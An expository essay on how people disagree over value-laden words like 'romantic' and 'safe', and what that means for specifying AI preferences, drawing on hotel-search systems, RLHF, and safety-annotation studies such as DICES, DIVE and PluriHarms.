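# Disagreement over the meaning of value-laden words, and the limits it sets on specifying preferences for AI

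## What happens when a preference is put into words?

Value-laden words, such as "safe", "romantic", "fair", "cruel" and "harmful", describe a thing and evaluate it at once. People use them to tell AI systems what to do, and AI companies use them to write down how their systems should behave. But people disagree about what the words cover. One guest may find a hotel romantic while another finds it badly lit. Between friends, this rarely causes much trouble. An AI system that acts on such a word, however, has to choose an interpretation, and any choice will fit some people's understanding and go against other people's. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people actually want, therefore faces an old problem about language, which is how far anyone can specify a preference in words that different people apply differently.

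Suppose a user asks an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as searching and paying on their behalf, to book a romantic hotel in a safe area for Saturday night. Dent (2026) reports in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* that Lola can already book trips, concert tickets and restaurants. An agent can look up a room's price and its distance from the station, but it can't look up whether a hotel is "romantic" or an area is "safe" until somebody decides which facts about the hotel or the street will represent those words.

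### From "romantic" to a database query

The research system OpineDB is a useful historical example because it made this substitution in steps that are easy to follow. Li, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Subjective Databases*, built it to answer searches that people phrase in their own words. They had reason to think such searches were common. When they asked 30 crowdworkers to list seven things other than cost that they would value in a hotel, the researchers classed 69% of the answers as subjective. Safety also came up when they asked similar questions about vacations, homes and cars.

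The running example for OpineDB was a search for a hotel in London that costs less than 150 euros a night, has really clean rooms and "is a romantic getaway". Checking the price took a simple numerical comparison. Room cleanliness was also fairly easy to check, because the database already had an attribute for it, which tallied phrases from guest reviews under a few labels from "very clean" to "very dirty". OpineDB compared the wording of the request with those phrases and found a close match.

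The system found no match for "romantic getaway", so it searched for favourable reviews that contained the phrase and counted which hotel attributes they also mentioned, giving less weight to attributes common in all kinds of reviews. It then replaced the phrase in the query with the highest-scoring attributes, "exceptional service or luxurious bathroom".

OpineDB then gave each hotel a degree of truth between 0 and 1 for every condition. It multiplied the degrees for "and" and used 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) for "or". If a hotel gets 0.7 for service and 0.4 for its bathrooms, joining the two with "or" makes its degree of romance 1 − (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.82. If the reviews had tended to praise service and bathrooms together, the system would have used "and", and the same hotel would have scored 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. Whether a hotel counts as romantic can therefore depend on which qualities reviewers tend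 to praise together.

Li and colleagues called service and bathrooms proxies, and wrote that these may not reflect the true meaning of the phrase. Some of the system's other substitutions are more obviously incomplete. For "kid friendly hotel" it arrived at very kind staff, but a family may also need a cot. Used on its own, the review-counting method picked the right attribute for about 73% of the hotel phrases in their test, where "right" meant the attribute that the researchers had marked as closest. The figure measures agreement with the researchers' idea of what each phrase was about, not whether guests would have enjoyed the hotel.

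The team also avoided fixed cut-offs, partly because they saw no meaningful way to set them. Tan (2019), in *Subjective Databases*, a talk on the same system, gave the example of a very clean, very luxurious hotel that costs $159 when the user's limit is $150. A search engine can rank hotels by how well they fit the request and let the user judge, but an agent that has to book one room, or report that nothing suitable exists, must decide for itself which hotels are good enough.

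Language models have since taken over much of this work, but requests still have to be translated into predefined attributes. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) describes a property-search assistant in which a language model first identifies the relevant search filters from a fixed list that somebody drew up beforehand, then fills in a value for each.

### The forms a specification can take

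The hotel request is a specification, a statement of what an AI system should aim at or avoid. Specifications take many forms besides requests, and the forms differ in who interprets them.

A programmer can write a reward by hand as a formula that scores a system's behaviour, and the system learns to maximise that score. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviews 95 papers on adapting language models to human preferences. Some of the older papers describe dialogue systems whose designers scored them on such things as length and tone, which a computer can check without help but which are far from what people mean by a good conversation.

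Most users can instruct a model only through prompts written in ordinary language, and prompts leave things out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. Its example is a prompt for a travel adviser that sets the tone and rules out handling bookings but doesn't mention visas. If a user then asks for a week in China, the adviser may or may not mention that they need one. The researchers tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks and found that models often fill such gaps. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. But when developers updated a model, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

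A labelling guide instructs annotators, the people or models that label examples as, say, safe or unsafe. Some guides give a definition that every annotator must follow. Others rely on the annotator's own judgment; one that Kirk and colleagues cite let annotators "interpret these concepts as they see fit".

Published rule documents, sometimes called constitutions, set out in general terms how a model should behave. Developers can also train on them by having a model judge which of two answers fits the principles better. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object that such principles are usually vague, and that nothing settles which one should take priority when several apply. One principle from a public consultation was that the AI "should always do the right thing", which is hard to disagree with. Kirk and colleagues suspect that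 this kind of vagueness is why values such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness get such wide assent. They borrow the term "empty signifier" for a word that people view favourably but give different meanings.

Finally, a developer can learn a reward from human choices. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, works roughly as follows. A trained language model produces several answers to the same prompt, and annotators choose the better one. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of answer annotators chose. They then adjust the original model so that its answers score well, usually with a penalty for departing too far from its original behavior.

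Much of the appeal of this process is that nobody has to define "better", since people can often recognise a good answer without being able to describe one. But the annotators still worked from a written question or guide, and had to decide what its words covered. The learned reward reflects those decisions in a form that is much harder to inspect than a sentence. The decisions can also come from very few people. In one influential project that Kirk and colleagues reviewed, 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback.

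### What a reading contains

The annotators each brought a reading to the task, as any user does to "romantic". A reading is one person's way of applying a word. It has four parts: the criteria the person looks at, the weight each criterion gets, the threshold (the degree of the quality at which the person starts to use the word), and the comparison class (the set of things against which the person judges). For example, two people can agree on a street's crime figures, yet one calls it safe compared with other big-city streets, while the other, who grew up in a village, finds it alarming.

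Klingefjord and colleagues, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, use the word "values" only for criteria that matter as more than a means to an end. If you are choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend, you need it to be open, but you care about its intimacy.

Now suppose Ana and Ben use the same two criteria for a romantic hotel, privacy and atmosphere. They have seen the same two hotels and gave them the same scores out of ten on both criteria. Ana puts a weight of 0.7 on privacy and 0.3 on atmosphere, while Ben puts 0.3 on privacy and 0.7 on atmosphere.

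| | Hotel X | Hotel Y |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 8 | 5 |
| Atmosphere | 4 | 8 |
| Ana's total | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8 | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.9 |
| Ben's total | 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.2 | 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.1 |

Ana and Ben both call a hotel romantic if its total is 6 or more. So Ana calls X romantic but not Y, and Ben calls Y romantic but not X. More photographs or reviews would not resolve their disagreement, because the two already agree about the hotels.

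People can easily miss a difference of this kind. If w is the weight on privacy, hotel X totals 4 + 4w and hotel Y totals 8 − 3w, so the totals are equal at w = 4/7, or about 0.57. But both hotels score at least 6 for any w between 1/2 and 2/3. Two people with weights of 0.52 and 0.65 would therefore both call both hotels romantic, and would discover their difference only when they had to pick one.

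Thresholds can cause errors even when the ranking is known. If Ana's threshold were 5.5, she would call both hotels romantic, and if it were 7, she would call neither romantic. Her ranking would be the same in both cases. An agent that had learned her ranking perfectly, but not her threshold, could therefore book a room in a hotel she would not call romantic.

People weigh shared criteria differently, and when they leave the weights out of a request, the system supplies its own. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 language models choose between real New York hotels and worked out from their choices how much each model would pay for quality. On identical tasks, the average price of the chosen room ranged from $247 to $393 a night, depending on the model. At a reference rate of $250 a night, GPT-5.4 would pay $107 more for one extra point of guest rating, while the smallest model in the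 same family would pay $500 more. Kireyev cautions that the dollar amounts depend on how the options are laid out, though the order of the models held up. A user who switches to a cheaper model may therefore get hotels chosen with a different trade-off between price and quality.

Respecting everything the user said is also not enough. *Trip+* (2026), a test of AI travel planners, found that plans could satisfy the explicit constraints but poorly match what users had left implicit.

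### Four sources of disagreement

The example of Ana and Ben is deliberately simple. Real people may also apply a word differently for reasons other than different weights, and the remedy depends on the reason.

The disagreement may come from a mistake. Ben rejects hotel X because he has been reading the reviews of another hotel with nearly the same name. Showing him the right page ends the disagreement.

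Another is missing context. Hadad, Iskander and colleagues (2026), in *HotelQuEST*, had 22 people write hotel requests for AI agents, and asked them to add a note on anything they had meant but not said. Of the 214 requests, 73.4% came with such a note. The person who wrote "Hotel for a solo traveler" turned out to want affordable places in safe neighbourhoods. Two agents, or two human travel agents, could easily have disagreed about the right hotel simply because neither knew that. (The note helps with the budget. On the other point it replaces one open question with the word "safe".)

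The wording of a preference can be unclear. Hadad and colleagues give the example of "dog-friendly", which could mean that dogs stay free, that they stay for a fee, or that the hotel admits them only to certain areas. Two guests may disagree over whether a hotel is dog-friendly and, once each explains what they meant, find that they agree about what the hotel allows and charges.

Sometimes the difference is in values, as with Ana and Ben. They know the same things and understand what each other means, but they care about different things, or about the same things to different degrees.

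These kinds of disagreement can be hard to tell apart from the outside. The weight Ana gives to privacy looks like a difference in values until Ben hears that strangers recognise her in every hotel bar. He may then say that he would weigh things the same way in her place, which would mean the disagreement came from missing context. The only way to find out is to correct the mistakes, supply the context, clear up the wording and see whether any disagreement remains.

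How much disagreement remains hardly matters for a single booking, since the agent can ask Ana what she likes. But a labelling guide or a rule document has to serve Ana, Ben and everyone else who uses the system. Clearer prompts and longer definitions should eventually be enough if little disagreement remains. If a lot remains, someone will think any single answer to what "romantic" or "safe" covers is wrong, however carefully it is written.

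## How much do people differ over what is romantic or safe?

People disagree about what is "romantic" or "safe", but it is hard to judge how much without a baseline. Words that nobody argues about make a useful one, because psychologists have found a good deal of variation in what people mean even by those.

### Finches, jackets and politicians

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, gave each of 1,799 people in the United States the name of one animal or American politician. Someone given "finch" saw all 36 possible pairs of nine other animals, such as a whale and a penguin, and chose the animal in each pair that was more similar to a finch. Each pair appeared twice. People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so most of them seem to have had stable views about these similarities.

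The researchers then sorted the people who had the same word into clusters with similar answers. Their method chooses the number of clusters by adding one only when it improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. A single cluster would predict individual answers badly, while one cluster per person would fit perfectly without explaining anything. The method also allows for the 12% of cases in which people contradicted themselves, so a few careless clicks shouldn't show up as a new meaning.

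With up to 100 people per word, this gave 5 to 13 clusters for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. A sample of that size will miss rare variants, so the researchers borrowed a formula from ecologists, who use it to estimate how many species live in a place when their traps have caught only some of them. If many species turn up in the traps just once, there are probably others that haven't turned up yet. In its basic form, the estimate is

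S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂),

where S is the number of clusters found, n is the number of people, f₁ is the number of clusters with one member and f₂ is the number with two. Suppose 100 people fall into ten clusters, of which four have one member and two have two. The formula then adds 0.99 × 16/4, or about 4, for a total of 14. Marti and colleagues used a refined version. Their estimates for single words ran from about 5 to 50, and they concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants.

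The ten variants matter because people were divided among them. The chance that two randomly chosen people belonged to the same cluster was between 14% and 70% for the animals, and between 13% and 33% for the politicians.

The clusters may not be separate meanings, since two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still point at the same birds when somebody says "finch". A second experiment came closer to the way people apply words. The researchers asked 1,000 people yes-or-no questions, such as whether a finch is smart, using 105 adjectives for the animals and 105 for the politicians, and found a similar number of clusters. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people split over whether seals are graceful. They also split over whether Donald Trump is interesting, though they agreed that he is rich. Evaluative words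 didn't always divide people, since most agreed that Trump isn't humble.

In the first experiment, participants also guessed, for each answer they gave, how many people out of 100 would agree with them. They tended to guess about two thirds, even for answers that hardly anyone shared, and their guesses rose only when real agreement was above roughly 80%. If people are this bad at noticing that their idea of a finch is unusual, a user who types "romantic" into a prompt probably has little sense of how unusual their reading of the word is, and so has little reason to explain it.

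Two papers from October 2026 describe a way to measure such differences from people's own words. In the first, *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz and Buehler (2026) asked 125 people to define nine everyday nouns, among them "plant", "jacket" and "chess", in 100 to 150 characters. A language model converted each definition into an embedding, a list of numbers that act as coordinates, so definitions with similar meanings are close together. The researchers measured the distance between each pair of definitions of a word on a scale from 0 to 1, and defined the word's "sharedness" as 1 minus the average distance. Sharedness was lowest for "plant" (0.787) and highest for "jacket" (0.847). These scores mean little except in comparison with each other, and they are not percentages of people who agree.

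To check the method, the researchers asked the same people which of two descriptions better matched their idea of a plant, for instance a tall oak in a forest or a small orchid in a pot. They predicted that each person would choose the description closer to their own definition. These predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 89% for how often people repeated their own choices. When the researchers used a different person's definition, they were still right 60.6% of the time. So a person's own short definition predicts how they apply a word only slightly better than someone else's does.

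In the follow-up *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz (2026) applied the method to an existing collection of word associations for 7,619 nouns. People agreed only slightly more about words for things they can see and touch than about abstract words. The correlation between concreteness and agreement was 0.17, so concreteness accounts for less than 3% of the variation in agreement across words. Durstewitz also suggests comparing words such as "cruel" and "brave" with "good" and "right", but leaves that to others.

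He tested 25 sensitive words on a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared its associations with people's. Distances between two people's answers varied about 3.4 times as much as distances between two of the model's. Some of that gap is expected, because twenty answers from one model are more like one person answering twenty times than twenty people answering once. But when many users let the same model interpret a word, they get that narrow range of interpretations.

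### Romantic love and romantic hotels

Most research on "romantic" concerns love, and much of it asks whether romantic love exists everywhere or is a European invention. Jankowiak and Fischer (1992), in *A Cross-Cultural Perspective on Romantic Love*, examined ethnographic records of 166 cultures. They counted romantic love as present if they found at least one sign of it, such as love songs, elopements or people's own accounts of longing. They found it in 147 cultures (88.5%) and suspected that ethnographers had overlooked it in the others.

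This is good evidence that romantic love is widespread, but weak evidence that people agree on what is romantic. The two anthropologists used their own definition, which was roughly an intense erotic attraction in which one person idealises another and expects the feeling to last for some time. The people in those 147 cultures didn't have to accept that definition, or agree with their neighbours about which gestures and places fit it. A single love song shows that somebody felt something the anthropologists recognised, even if its listeners would have disagreed about whether a particular evening was romantic.

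In *Cross-Cultural Analysis of Models of Romantic Love Among U.S. Residents, Russians, and Lithuanians*, De Munck and colleagues (2011) asked people what they associate with romantic love. All three groups included passion, constant thoughts of the other person and a wish for that person's happiness. Americans also included friendship and comfort, which Russians and Lithuanians rarely did. Russians and Lithuanians were more likely to describe romantic love as temporary or as a fairy tale. A quiet guesthouse where a couple can play cards by the fire might therefore be romantic by the American criteria but merely pleasant by the Russian and Lithuanian ones.

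To call a hotel romantic is to say something like that it suits or encourages romantic love. Two people with exactly the same idea of love may still disagree about whether a hotel is romantic, for example because they disagree about whether candles help. Researchers have studied judgments of "romantic" far less than judgments of "safe", which AI developers need in large numbers to train and test their systems.

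### Safety as acceptable risk

Lowrance (1976) argued in *Of Acceptable Risk* that a thing is safe if people judge its risks to be acceptable. "Safe" looks more factual than "romantic" because one can count accidents and crimes. But on his account, measurement can establish only how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and deciding whether to accept that risk is a value judgment.

Suppose Ana and Ben both know that one in 20,000 walks down a certain street at night ends in a robbery. Ana thinks a good restaurant is worth the risk, but Ben, who has his daughter with him, does not. As with the two hotels, they disagree without disputing the facts.

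Safety standards depend on value judgments, because whoever sets the limit decides how much risk other people should put up with. Engineers and regulators can then call things safe without consulting anybody's values, by checking them against that limit.

Lowrance's account fits a street or a toaster fairly well, because nearly everyone counts a robbery or a burn as a harm. People may disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is harmful at all. One reader takes a joke about their religion as a harm, another finds it only a bit rude, and a third doesn't notice it. So annotators who label AI output as safe or unsafe can differ over what counts as harm, how likely it is, whose harm matters, and how much of it to accept.

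### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers who want to know how far annotators agree can't rely on the percentage of matching labels, since some labels match by luck. If two annotators each label 90% of conversations "safe" without reading any of them, they will still agree about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Measures of inter-rater reliability correct for this. A common one is Krippendorff's alpha:

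α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the annotators agree no more than they would if their labels were shuffled. Krippendorff's usual advice is to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8, and to draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.8.

For example, suppose two annotators label ten conversations. Both choose "safe" for seven and "unsafe" for one, and they split on the other two, so the observed disagreement is 0.2. The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 20, without replacement, differ. Since 16 labels are "safe" and 4 are "unsafe", that probability is 2 × (16/20) × (4/19), or about 0.337. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.337, or about 0.41, even though the annotators agree on 80% of the conversations.

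Now suppose that the same two annotators label ten other conversations, with more unsafe ones among them, and again split on two.

| | First ten | Second ten |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "safe" | 7 | 4 |
| Both say "unsafe" | 1 | 4 |
| Split | 2 | 2 |
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 0.337 | 0.526 |
| Alpha | 0.41 | 0.62 |

Alpha rises from 0.41 to 0.62 although the annotators split exactly as often as before. A value of alpha therefore belongs to particular people labelling particular material, and nobody can quote it as the amount of agreement on "safe" in general. (When annotators use a scale instead of two labels, researchers usually count a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a wide one.)

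### Chatbot replies, images and requests

Most projects that collect safety labels use three to five annotators per item, which is too few to tell an even split from one odd opinion. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues recruited 123 people in the United States, who each rated the same 350 conversations. In each conversation, a person had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something undesirable. The annotators judged the chatbot's last reply by answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy, and a single "yes" marked the reply as unsafe. The researchers removed 19 annotators for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 36,400 ratings from 104 people. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

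Those totals don't show whether people agreed about the same conversations. In a talk covered by AIhub's *#NeurIPS2023 invited talk* (2024), Aroyo said that even with the full panel of annotators, the numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" ratings were too close for a clear consensus on about 20% of the conversations. Smaller panels make opinion look more evenly divided than it is. The share was between 23% and 35% with 20 to 50 annotators, and around 40% or more with fewer than 20.

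The company's own safety experts, who write the guidelines for annotators, also labelled the conversations. An expert's label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on only 4%. Carelessness on either side would likely have produced a more even split. The experts probably had a lower threshold for "unsafe", or were looking for things that the crowd didn't count.

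*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study on images. Its data set, DIVE, has 1,000 AI-generated images, each paired with the prompt that produced it. Each of the 637 annotators rated about 50 pairs on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful", giving roughly 32 ratings per pair. The paper reports an overall inter-rater reliability of 0.24 and cites Krippendorff for the measure. If the measure works like Krippendorff's alpha, the annotators disagreed about three quarters as much as they would have by chance.

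Agreement of 0.24 is very low, but the researchers deliberately chose images that were likely to divide people. An earlier project had collected six judgments of each image, and the researchers prioritized images on which those six were evenly split. Agreement might be quite different on a random sample of AI-generated images.

The annotators could also leave comments, and *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analyses the 5,372 they wrote. The form offered categories for bias, violence and sexual content, but many people raised other concerns. Distorted faces frightened them, and some objected that a picture was badly made or didn't match its prompt. One prompt asked for red paint over a sleeping man, and annotators marked the result as violent in 28 responses and as not harmful in four. Several people wrote that the paint looked like blood, and one that the picture needed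 context. A third of the annotators never left a comment, so the comments come from the more talkative ones, but they show people using criteria that the form's designers hadn't thought of.

Ratings of harm also depend on who might be harmed. The DIVE annotators rated both how harmful they found an image themselves and how harmful others would find it, and on average they gave higher scores for others. If a labelling guide only tells annotators to mark whether an image is "harmful", each annotator has to decide whether to answer for themselves or for others.

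*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings of requests to an AI assistant, rather than of AI output as in the chatbot and image studies. One hundred people in the United States each rated the same 150 requests, which gave 15,000 ratings. The scale ran from 0 to 100, with a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and a question about how to traffic children as an example of 100. Annotators were to follow their own values for ratings in between.

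A language model had written the requests in versions ranging from innocent to plainly harmful. The researchers took most of theirs from the middle of that range and included a few obvious cases as a check. The average rating was 6.6 for the obviously harmless requests and 92 for the obviously harmful ones. Ratings varied much more between people for requests of intermediate and fairly high harm, such as one asking which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm. A student, a nurse or a person in danger might ask that.

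All three projects concentrated on difficult material, so their results don't show how often such material comes up. It may be rare for an assistant that mostly helps with recipes and spreadsheets, but borderline requests are a large part of the work of a filter that decides which requests to block.

### How much does a person's group explain?

Safety ratings in DICES differ between groups. In one conversation, the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user got back. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of the 23 Black annotators called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White annotators. The gap is easy to understand given the history of lynching in the United States. If disagreement over "safe" ran mainly between groups, developers could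 deal with much of it by writing one specification for each group.

But even here, people within each group disagreed a lot. The percentages work out to 16 of the 23 Black annotators and 9 of the 25 White annotators calling the reply unsafe. Someone who always guessed "unsafe" would guess 25 of the 48 answers correctly. Someone who knew each person's race, and guessed the majority answer for that person's group, would get 32 right. Race accounts for about 11% of the variance in these answers, even though Homan and colleagues picked this conversation to illustrate a group difference.

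They also fitted a statistical model to 101,286 ratings from 252 annotators, covering the 350 conversations and 990 others that people in the United States and India had rated. With other factors held constant, neither race nor gender alone made a clear difference to the ratings, but some combinations of the two did. South Asian women were more likely than White annotators to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Some of the other groups were very small. For example, the model estimated a strong reaction to severe content among Indigenous annotators, but there were only ten of them.

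The group factors in the model explain between 28% and 30% of the variation, but they include the phase in which the researchers collected each rating as well as demographic group. The last phase contained more unsafe conversations by design, so this figure is not the share that demographic group alone explains.

The DIVE researchers could compare groups more cleanly because they had recruited similar numbers of people from each of 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. They estimated a 0.55 probability that a woman gave a higher harm score than a man, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The equivalent probability was 0.57 for Black and White annotators and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest age groups. These differences are statistically significant but small. When the annotators judged how harmful others would find the images, the probability fell to 0.52 for women and men and to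 0.53 for Black and White annotators.

Rastogi and colleagues also divided the agreement within each group by that group's agreement with everyone else. A ratio of 1 means that members agree with each other as much as with outsiders. The ratio was 1.04 for all women and 1.12 for all Black annotators. It was highest, at 1.39, for Black annotators in the youngest age group. If that group's agreement with outsiders were the same as the overall agreement, about 0.24, agreement within the group would be about 0.33. That is a real difference, but 0.33 is still far below the 0.8 that Krippendorff asks for.

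Which group agrees most can also depend on how one measures agreement. In DICES, Latine annotators had the highest inter-rater reliability. But when Aroyo and colleagues measured the share of each group that chose its most popular answer, White annotators had the highest share.

PluriHarms gives the most direct estimate of how much people's backgrounds explain their harm ratings. Li, Mire and colleagues collected the annotators' demographic details and their answers about values, moral views, empathy and experience of online abuse. Together, these traits explained 2.3% of the variance in the ratings. When the researchers let the traits interact, so that education, say, could matter more for people with certain values, the figure rose to 6.9%. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved children or crime, explained 27%.

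The first two figures somewhat understate the role of background, because the total variance includes differences between requests, which facts about annotators can't explain. Excluding the 27%, the 6.9% becomes a bit under a tenth of the remaining variance. The true share could be higher, since the researchers' list of features won't have captured every difference between requests, but it would have to be several times higher for background to explain most of the disagreement. Models given some of a person's own ratings also predicted that person's other ratings better than models given only averages, which suggests that much of the variation is individual.

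The choice of annotators still matters. Rastogi and colleagues simulated ordinary safety reviews, with five ratings per image, and compared panels drawn from one group with panels drawn from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged between 24 and 28 that the panels drawn from everyone else passed as safe. That is only 5% or 6% of the category, but a company with a mostly White panel would probably have missed many of these images, and would have had no way of noticing.

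These estimates have two large gaps. First, the annotators for PluriHarms and for the 350 DICES conversations all lived in the United States, and the larger DICES collection added only India. Differences between countries may well be greater than differences between groups within one country. Second, a low reliability score doesn't show whether annotators sincerely disagreed, made mistakes, or were given badly designed tasks or poor material. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to tell sincere differences of belief apart from the other causes.

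## Which disagreements come from error or missing context, and which from values?

People can disagree a great deal when no values are at stake. For *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), annotators sorted images by how much cloud hid the view. A "cloudy" image had substantial cloud in it, while in an "obscured" one the cloud hid most or all of the view. When the reference annotator had marked an image "cloudy", the others chose "obscured" 59% of the time and "cloudy" only 21% of the time. The reference annotator wasn't consistent either. On relabelling 232 images after three months, the same person changed 54% of the exact labels. (The changes were mostly small: of the 161 images that got a visibility rating both times, 94% moved by one step at most.)

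A low reliability score for "safe" could arise in the same way. One check is to have people label the same things twice. Suppose Ana and Ben have exactly the same view of which replies are safe, but each enters the wrong label 10% of the time. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the replies, and Ana will also agree with her own earlier labels 82% of the time. Now suppose they make no mistakes but sincerely disagree about 18% of the replies. They will again agree on 82%, but Ana will repeat her own labels perfectly, so the two cases can be distinguished only by having people label the replies again. Marti and colleagues allowed for this by showing people every pair of animals twice.

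People can also be consistent about one part of a task and not another. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment did in the story. Months later the expert cut the texts in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. This is only one reader, but it suggests that a single figure for consistency can hide such differences.

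Even a stable difference between two people needn't be a difference in values. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), annotators agreed 66% of the time across all rounds on whether an item showed stigma, but only 39% of the time in the third round, when a new annotator joined. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the items, and the two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. With rates this far apart, the newcomer and the 30% annotator would have disagreed on 36.7% of the items even if they had ranked them all in the same order, from least to most stigmatising. The newcomer may have had less practice, a lower threshold or a different idea of stigma, and any of these could have produced the same agreement score.

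Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, express the problem in a formula adapted from survey research. The label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t is

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt,

where μ_j is the true label, β_j is error that comes from the item being hard or ambiguous, ρ_i is the annotator's stable tendency, and σ_ijt is passing noise, such as tiredness. An agreement score lumps the last three together. Repeated labels help to separate ρ from σ, but ρ still covers people who lack medical training, people who don't take much care and people with strong ideological views.

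The formula also assumes that each item has one true label. Chew and colleagues give a second version for value-laden tasks, in which each annotator can have their own true label. A stable difference between annotators that counts as error in the first version can be part of the truth in the second. Their method helps researchers judge which version better fits a set of labels, but researchers need to know more about how a person understands the word to learn why that person labels as they do.

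### Working out each annotator's rule

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three causes of disagreement over safety. Annotators may misunderstand the task or carry it out badly, which calls for training and quality control. The policy they apply may be unclear, which calls for better wording. Or they may hold different views of what is harmful, which calls for deliberation about how to include those views. Asking annotators for their reasons is expensive, and psychologists have found that people often can't report accurately on how they reached a decision, so the researchers inferred the reasons from the annotators' labels.

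The researchers began with a list of concepts that might matter to safety, such as "weaponry" and "drug acquisition", which a language model had drawn from existing safety data. Software then marked each concept as present or absent in each text. These marks were meant to be factual, showing whether a text mentioned a weapon, for example, but not whether the mention was harmful. An algorithm then looked for a short rule, built from ANDs and ORs, that reproduced one annotator's labels. Part of the rule for GPT-4o, which the researchers tested as an annotator, was "unsafe if the text concerns explosives, or if it concerns both a type of drug and an exchange of goods or services". Any text the rule didn't catch counted as safe. To compare two annotators, the researchers listed the parts of one rule that were missing from the other.

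The researchers tested the method on language models, where they could control the answer. When they told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, the resulting rules differed where expected. On new texts, the rules matched the models' labels between 71% and 83% of the time, so they roughly summarize how an annotator decides.

The researchers then fitted a rule to each human annotator's labels in DICES, a dataset in which people judged a chatbot's last reply to a provocative user. They fitted another rule to the safety experts' labels and looked for parts of the individual annotators' rules that were missing from the experts' rule.

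Some annotators called a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely. They had mistakenly judged the user's message instead of the reply, and clearer instructions should help. Others called a reply unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, which they apparently took as accepting what the user had said. A third complaint was about friendly follow-up questions, which can draw a user further into a harmful topic. The experts had labelled both kinds of reply safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover either, and Oesterling and colleagues think the annotators who objected to deflection had a point.

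This comparison could only reveal extra reasons to call a reply unsafe. But when the experts and the crowd disagreed, the experts were usually stricter, so the three findings probably explain a fairly small part of their disagreement.

To look for differences in values, the researchers fitted a rule to the majority label within each demographic group. The rule for Millennials had a part that the rule for older annotators lacked. It applied to a conversation where a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call the reply unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. College-educated annotators objected to a reply that could pass for medical advice (tea for a cough), while annotators with a high school education or less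 labelled it safe.

Two rules can look different and still catch the same conversations. The researchers therefore looked at conversations that one group called unsafe and another called safe, and measured the share that only the distinctive parts of the first group's rule caught. This share was often low for White annotators. The distinctive parts of their rules tended to be other ways of catching conversations that both groups had called unsafe, so it would have been a mistake to read those parts as a list of White annotators' values.

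Oesterling and colleagues say their method shows what annotators disagree on "but not why". The college graduates may have cared more about medical caution, or they may have had a different estimate of how often a cough signals something serious. If their estimates differed, better information about coughs could change their labels or the other group's.

### When a clarification takes sides

The researchers explained objections to deflection, or changing the subject, in two ways. They attributed individual annotators' objections to an unclear policy, but treated Millennials' objections in the flat-Earth conversation as a difference in values. Both explanations are reasonable, and the researchers themselves warn that the boundary is blurry, because clarifying a policy often means making a value choice. Their example is a principle that tells a model to "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense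 of brotherhood". Nobody could make that precise without deciding whose understanding of equality to use.

One rough way to tell whether an ambiguity hides a difference in values is to ask whether people mind which way it is settled. Two guests who meant different things by "dog-friendly" will usually be content with either meaning, as long as the booking site explains which one it uses. But suppose an annotator thinks a chatbot should challenge a racist remark, and the company clarifies that changing the subject counts as safe. If she follows the new rule, the agreement score will rise, but she will still think the rule is wrong.

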